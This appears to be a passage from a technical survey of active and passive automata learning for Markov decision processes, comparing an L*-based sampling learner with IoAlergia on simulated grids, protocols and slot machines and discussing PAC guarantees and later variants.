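Rare transitions are the main difficulty. Suppose that each button press has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the machine for good. A million presses would almost certainly not reveal this, and the learned model would put the probability of a breakdown at 0. But a user who keeps pressing the button will eventually break the machine with probability 1, so an error of one in a billion in the model leads to the largest possible error in the predicted probability of a breakdown.

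PAC methods for properties without a deadline have therefore often relied on extra knowledge. According to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), one earlier method requires knowing which transitions are possible, and others require knowing the smallest non-zero transition probability. Daca and coauthors observed in 2017 that statistical guarantees require some such information even for Markov chains, and later work formalised this.

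The L*-based learner also doesn't fit the usual PAC setting, which assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution. The distribution of an MDP's traces depends on the scheduler, and this learner changes its scheduler as it learns. Tappler and colleagues note that they could have fixed the scheduler in advance, but that this would have made learning less efficient and less accurate. In 2021 they left PAC learnability as an open problem that they considered difficult but worth studying.

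The question was still open in October 2026. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, call the L*-based method the nearest prior art to theirs. They report that a survey of open problems, *A Research Agenda for Active Automata Learning* (Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2026), identifies a gap in the L*-based method: its transition probabilities are plain fractions of counts, with no confidence intervals for statistical error. Challenge 27 in the survey is to find out whether approximate automata learning with PAC guarantees is possible for quantitative systems.

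PAC results exist for regular decision processes (RDPs), and *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021) is an early example. In an RDP, the next observation depends on the whole history through the hidden state of a finite automaton. The formal definition is nearly the same as in the L*-based setting. In both, the learner does not see the state, the state and the input determine a distribution over outputs, and the observed output then fixes the next state. An RDP becomes a deterministic labelled MDP if each automaton state is split according to the last observation. Murjani and Patel nevertheless contrast RDPs with the L*-based setting, where the process is Markov once the state is known.

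The larger difference is in the learning problem. In 2023, Cipollone and coauthors gave the first provably efficient algorithm for learning in RDPs from a fixed set of recordings. It returns a policy, a rule for choosing actions to earn reward, with a PAC bound on how far it falls short of the best one. One good policy is not enough for model checking, which considers all schedulers.

The bound on the required amount of data is also proportional to 1/μ₀, where μ₀ measures how well the recordings distinguish the automaton's states. μ₀ can shrink exponentially with the number of states, and Murjani and Patel found that it was exactly zero in three of their four test environments. In one of them, a maze, the recorded policy always waits, but only running would reveal whether the environment's behavior depends on an earlier cue. No amount of such data can separate a model with memory from one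 without. An active learner that gives every input a positive probability will eventually try running, but that alone does not determine how many tests it needs.

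## How it compares with IoAlergia and with later learners

Tappler and colleagues compared the sampling learner with IoAlergia on four simulated systems with known models. They treated each model as a black box during learning, then measured how close the learned models came to it. IoAlergia received traces with random inputs. These traces averaged about eight outputs each, and their combined length matched that of the sampling learner's traces. The journal article reports averages over ten runs per setting.

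### Two measures of accuracy

One measure is the error in model-checking results. Tappler and colleagues chose several properties for each system and used the model checker PRISM to compute each property's maximum probability on the true and learned models. The measured error depends on which properties they chose.

The other measure, the bisimilarity distance, compares the models as wholes. It assigns a distance d(s, t) to each state s of one model and state t of the other:

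- If s and t show different outputs, d(s, t) = 1.
- Otherwise, d(s, t) = λ · max over all inputs i of W(i).

W(i) is the smallest average distance between next states over all ways of pairing up the two next-state distributions after input i. The factor λ, here 0.9, gives less weight to later differences. The distance between two models is the distance between their initial states, and it is 0 only if the models behave identically.

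If two coffee machines succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the best pairing after a button press at a beep matches coffee with coffee 80% of the time and init with init 10% of the time. The remaining 10% pairs coffee with init, at a distance of 1. Solving the equations gives a distance of 0.33 between the beep states and 0.30 between the machines. If the success probabilities differed by only 0.01, the machines would be 0.04 apart. The distance is larger than the gap in probability because a user can return to the beep state repeatedly, and each return offers another chance to see a difference.

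### The main results

Each pair of values in the table below gives the sampling learner's result first and IoAlergia's second. Every query is for a maximum probability. For the two grids, it is the probability of reaching the goal within 11 and 14 steps; for the coin protocol, of finishing without a counter ever showing 5; and for the slot machine, of winning the top prize. The slot machine appears twice because Tappler and colleagues tried two stopping thresholds for the share of unambiguous rows.

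| System | True states | Learned states | Distance | Query, true | Query, learned | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 35 | 35.0 / 19.9 | 0.17 / 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.21 | 179 / 18 |
| Large grid | 72 | 72.0 / 33.1 | 0.15 / 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.02 | 177 / 21 |
| Coin protocol | 272 | 164.1 / 94.4 | 0.12 / 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.53 | 4,157 / 1.5 |
| Slot machine, threshold 0.9 | 109 | 107.7 / 88.5 | 0.17 / 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 1,884 / 40 |
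| Slot machine, threshold 0.99 | 109 | 109.6 / 97.8 | 0.06 / 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.41 | 9,039 / 1,073 |

The sampling learner's advantage over IoAlergia is clearest on the two grids. A robot moves in four directions over concrete, sand, mud and grass, and it may slip diagonally, with a probability that depends on the terrain it is entering. Moves onto concrete always succeed, while moves onto mud fail 40% of the time. The robot observes only the terrain under it, whether it has hit a wall and whether it has reached the goal, so many positions look alike. The sampling learner found the right number of states in all ten runs on both grids, while IoAlergia merged away about half of them.

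Random inputs explore such a system poorly. Muškardin and colleagues later estimated that random inputs reach the goal of the larger grid within 50 steps in only a few percent of runs. IoAlergia's traces were also much shorter than 50 steps, so they provided little evidence about the area around the goal.

The FM 2019 paper had already reported the same pattern for the small grid. With about 3.1 million outputs each, the sampling learner produced a model with 35 states and a distance of 0.14, while IoAlergia produced one with 21 states and a distance of 0.52.

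### Where the advantage shrinks

The shared coin protocol is a randomised procedure by which two processes try to agree on heads or tails. The sampling learner found only 164 of its 272 states, but its models were still closer to the truth than IoAlergia's by bisimilarity distance, and they were more accurate on four of the eight queries. IoAlergia was more accurate on two. The true maximum probability that both processes end with tails is 0.556, while IoAlergia's models gave 0.637 and the sampling learner's gave 0.671. With a limit of fewer than 40 steps, IoAlergia was off by 0.006 and the sampling learner by 0.046.

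Both methods failed on the other two queries, which concern the processes finishing in disagreement, one with heads and the other with tails. Someone verifying the protocol would most want to know about this outcome. Its true maximum probability is 0.1069, but it was 0 in every learned model. Tappler and colleagues explain that many states are very unlikely to appear within a limited number of steps. Even the scheduler most likely to produce disagreement does so in fewer than 40 steps with a probability of only 0.0017. The sampling learner's traces had fewer than five outputs on average, while the protocol needs at least 14 steps to finish.

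The slot machine is difficult because the learner must separate states that differ only slightly in their probabilities. Each spin of a reel shows a bar or an apple, and bars become less likely with each round. With the threshold at 0.9, the two methods were almost equally accurate on the prizes. Raising it to 0.99 cut the sampling learner's distance from 0.17 to 0.06 but increased the average amount of data from 6.3 million to 30.5 million outputs. Four of the ten runs reached the limit of 18,000 learning rounds without meeting the stopping condition.

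IoAlergia gained little from the extra data. Its distance fell from 0.28 to 0.26, and its estimate for the top prize moved further from the truth, from 0.39 to 0.41. It was still slightly closer to the truth on one query, the chance of seeing three apples and winning nothing.

### How fair the comparison was

The sampling learner used a constant significance level α, while IoAlergia used a shrinking ε, as in one of Mao and colleagues' two configurations. On the small grid ε was about 0.005, so IoAlergia's Hoeffding bound was 28% higher than the sampling learner's for the same counts. On the slot machine with the stricter threshold it was 54% higher. A higher bound leads to more merging, and IoAlergia's models were too small on every system. Tappler and colleagues report that IoAlergia performed well with this setting, but the article gives no results for other settings.

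Tappler and colleagues checked whether better traces alone explained the sampling learner's advantage. When they ran IoAlergia on the traces that the sampling learner had collected, its models were often less accurate than those it learned from random traces, especially by bisimilarity distance. They therefore reported only the results from random traces, which were more favourable to IoAlergia. The check rules out the simplest explanation, that the sampling learner's traces are better for any algorithm. It doesn't show how IoAlergia would do with traces chosen to suit it, as in Chen and Nielsen's active version, which the experiments left out.

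The most visible drawback of L*-based learning is its runtime. It took about 69 minutes on average to learn the coin protocol, compared with less than two seconds for IoAlergia, mostly because preparing its equivalence tests takes longer as the state space grows. Tappler and colleagues respond that communicating with a real system usually takes far longer than the learner's own computations, as they had found when learning models of message brokers. If each trace took 20 milliseconds, sampling for the stricter slot-machine setting would take 52.4 hours, compared with 2.5 hours of learning.

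This argument is weaker for the coin protocol. At 20 milliseconds per trace, its 168,504 traces would take 56 minutes, less time than the learning itself took.

The two learners' data also had the same total length in this example, but the sampling learner used more, shorter traces. In the stricter slot-machine setting, it used 9.4 million traces and IoAlergia used 3.8 million. At the same rate, IoAlergia's traces would take only 21 hours to sample. The comparison is even if every step takes the same time, but it favours the sampling learner if resets are slow.

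Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025), in *Automata Learning*, cite the experiments as evidence that active learners perform better overall. But they point out that active learners for probabilistic systems reset so often that they sample the states near the start too much and the rest too little. Their own learner, for deterministic systems with random delays, first learns the structure and then plans an efficient route through all the transitions that need more samples. It can plan this route because only the delays are random, whereas in an MDP a tester can't be sure which state an input will lead to.

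All four systems were simulations that satisfied the determinism assumption, and the same team implemented both learners. The results are good evidence that the sampling learner can recover structure that IoAlergia misses, but they do not show how well either method works on a real device.

### A cheaper version of the active learner

Muškardin later worked with Tappler, Aichernig and Ingo Pill to reduce the number of tests. They changed both the kind of model and how the learner collects data.

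Their learner builds a stochastic Mealy machine, in which outputs belong to transitions instead of states. For each state and input, the machine has a probability distribution over pairs of next state and output. The coffee machine needs two states instead of three, because init and coffee differ only in their output. On a grid, a Mealy machine needs only one state for a tile, while an MDP needs separate states for standing on the tile and for having just hit a wall there. The 72-state grid becomes a Mealy machine with 42 states. For model checking, one can convert the machine into an MDP by creating a state for each pair of a Mealy state and an output that leads into it, plus a new initial state.

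A new kind of query, the tree query, replaces the fixed number of tests per round and the user-set threshold for completeness. If a row is compatible with c representatives, each of its cells receives the weight

max(2(c − 1), 1)

A row that fits one representative has weight 1, and a row that fits three has weight 4. The learner sets the number of tests to half the sum of the weights and picks inputs in proportion to the weights further down the tree, so most of the testing goes to rows whose state is still uncertain. It also sorts its equivalence tests by length, because it is easier to collect enough data on a short counterexample.

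Muškardin and colleagues also changed the stopping rule, so that the new learner stops when the share of unambiguous rows levels off instead of waiting for it to reach 0.99. On the larger grid and a model of the MQTT messaging protocol, they saw that the share levelled off at about 0.8, when the model-checking errors were already close to zero. Waiting for 0.99 would have wasted tests.

They evaluated the learner on the two grids, the slot machine and three network protocols. The protocol models came from earlier learning experiments on deterministic systems, and they made these models random by giving selected transitions a chance of crashing. The table compares the number of traces and the average error in the model-checking results. "Improved" is the new learner, which can build either kind of model. IoAlergia received as many traces as the original sampling learner.

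| System | Traces, original | Traces, improved (MDP) | Traces, improved (Mealy) | Error, original | Error, improved (Mealy) | Error, IoAlergia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 391,530 | 68,736 | 44,954 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.667 |
| Large grid | 515,950 | 199,789 | 113,690 | 0.069 | 0.040 | 0.163 |
| MQTT | 300,500 | 68,964 | 39,904 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| TCP | 279,423 | 98,333 | 54,514 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.190 |
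| Bluetooth | 317,446 | 94,525 | 35,605 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.100 |
| Slot machine | 1,567,487 | 456,243 | 622,285 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.350 |

The improved learner with Mealy machines needed 2.5 to 8.9 times fewer traces than the original, at similar accuracy. Most of the saving came from the new sampling and stopping rules, which cut the number of traces by a factor of 2.6 to 5.7 when the learner still built MDPs. Switching to Mealy machines cut the number by a further factor of 1.5 to 2.7 on five of the systems.

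Switching to Mealy machines lost part of the gain on the slot machine, where learning a Mealy machine took 36% more traces than learning an MDP and about five times as long. The slot machine's smallest MDP is only slightly larger than its smallest Mealy machine, and many of the MDP's states have distinctive outputs, so an MDP learner can tell those states apart without any statistics. Results on randomly generated models also depended on the system's structure. One set of ten-state Mealy machines took 19,000 traces to learn as Mealy machines and 398,000 as MDPs. When the random system was an MDP, Mealy learning usually took more traces, by up to 73%. A tester does not know the structure in advance, but Muškardin and colleagues expect Mealy machines to suit most real systems.

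They also tried Pearson's chi-squared test in place of the Hoeffding test on the MQTT and Bluetooth models. Both tests produced accurate models, but the chi-squared results varied more between runs. The Hoeffding test performed slightly better, with lower errors and low learning effort.

IoAlergia's errors in this table differ greatly from those in the journal article, although the properties for the grids and the slot machine came from that article. The journal's figures imply an average error of 0.66 on the larger grid, four times the new value, and about 0.04 on the slot machine, roughly a ninth of the new value. Differences in trace lengths, parameters or implementation could explain this. IoAlergia comes last in both studies, but the size of its disadvantage evidently depends on the set-up and is close to zero on MQTT.

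### Learning without determinism

Two members of the original team, Bacci and Larsen, also worked on a method that does not require deterministic MDPs. In *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)*, Bacci, Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues (2021) adapted a classic procedure for fitting models with hidden states. The procedure starts from a model with a chosen number of states and calculates, for each trace, how likely the system was to be in each state at each step. It then computes the expected number of times each transition occurred and uses these counts to update the model's probabilities. It repeats these steps until the model's fit to the data barely improves.

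This method allows several paths to explain the same trace, so it could represent the coffee machine with the hidden jam, which neither IoAlergia nor the sampling learner can do exactly. But the user has to choose the number of states, and too many can lead to overfitting. In the active version, the learner favours inputs it has rarely tried in the states where the system probably is.

Bacci and colleagues compared this version with the FM 2019 results on the small grid. It used 1,200 traces and about 24,000 outputs, 130 times fewer outputs than the sampling learner. Its 19-state model had a distance of 0.36 from the true model, between the sampling learner's 0.14 and IoAlergia's 0.52, and its largest error on the three queries was 0.18. The methods used such different amounts of data that the results do not show which learns more from each test. The grid is also deterministic, so the comparison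 does not test the method's main advantage.

The method multiplies the old probabilities at each update, so a transition with probability 0 stays at 0. If the system produces a trace that is impossible in the current model, the trace will remain impossible in the next one. The sampling learner avoids this weakness by using equivalence tests to search for such traces.

### Improvements to IoAlergia

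AALpy, the open-source Python library that contains the improved active learner, now also has a general framework for passive learning algorithms that merge states. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) uses this framework to rebuild IoAlergia and create several variants. One checks a merge against the combined counts of the merged states instead of the counts in the original prefix tree, although this breaks the statistical test's assumption that the samples are independent. Another compares all possible merges and picks the one with the most evidence for it. A third uses knowledge about the system to forbid certain merges.

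They tested these variants on a car alarm that fails to register a closing door 10% of the time, using only 200 traces of 10 to 20 steps. Standard IoAlergia merged too many states and produced a model with one state too few. A combination of the first two variants made only one mistake, merging the faulty armed state with the working one, which hides some of the information about how to reproduce the fault. The variant with knowledge of the car's locks and doors produced the same model. This is one small example without an active learner for comparison, but it suggests that standard IoAlergia is no longer the strongest passive baseline.

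### What the learners have been used for

Shijubo and colleagues' testing tool combines the sampling learner with probabilistic model checking and statistical tests to look for violations of safety requirements. In their experiments, it outperformed an existing approach, especially on a large grid and on a slot machine with limited outputs. These benchmarks are again simulated, and Shijubo and colleagues name larger and more practical case studies as future work.

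Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) used IoAlergia in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, they learned models of an agent's environment from traces of its own exploration, then used the models to build shields, which block actions that are too risky. They mention L*-based learning as a possible alternative to IoAlergia.
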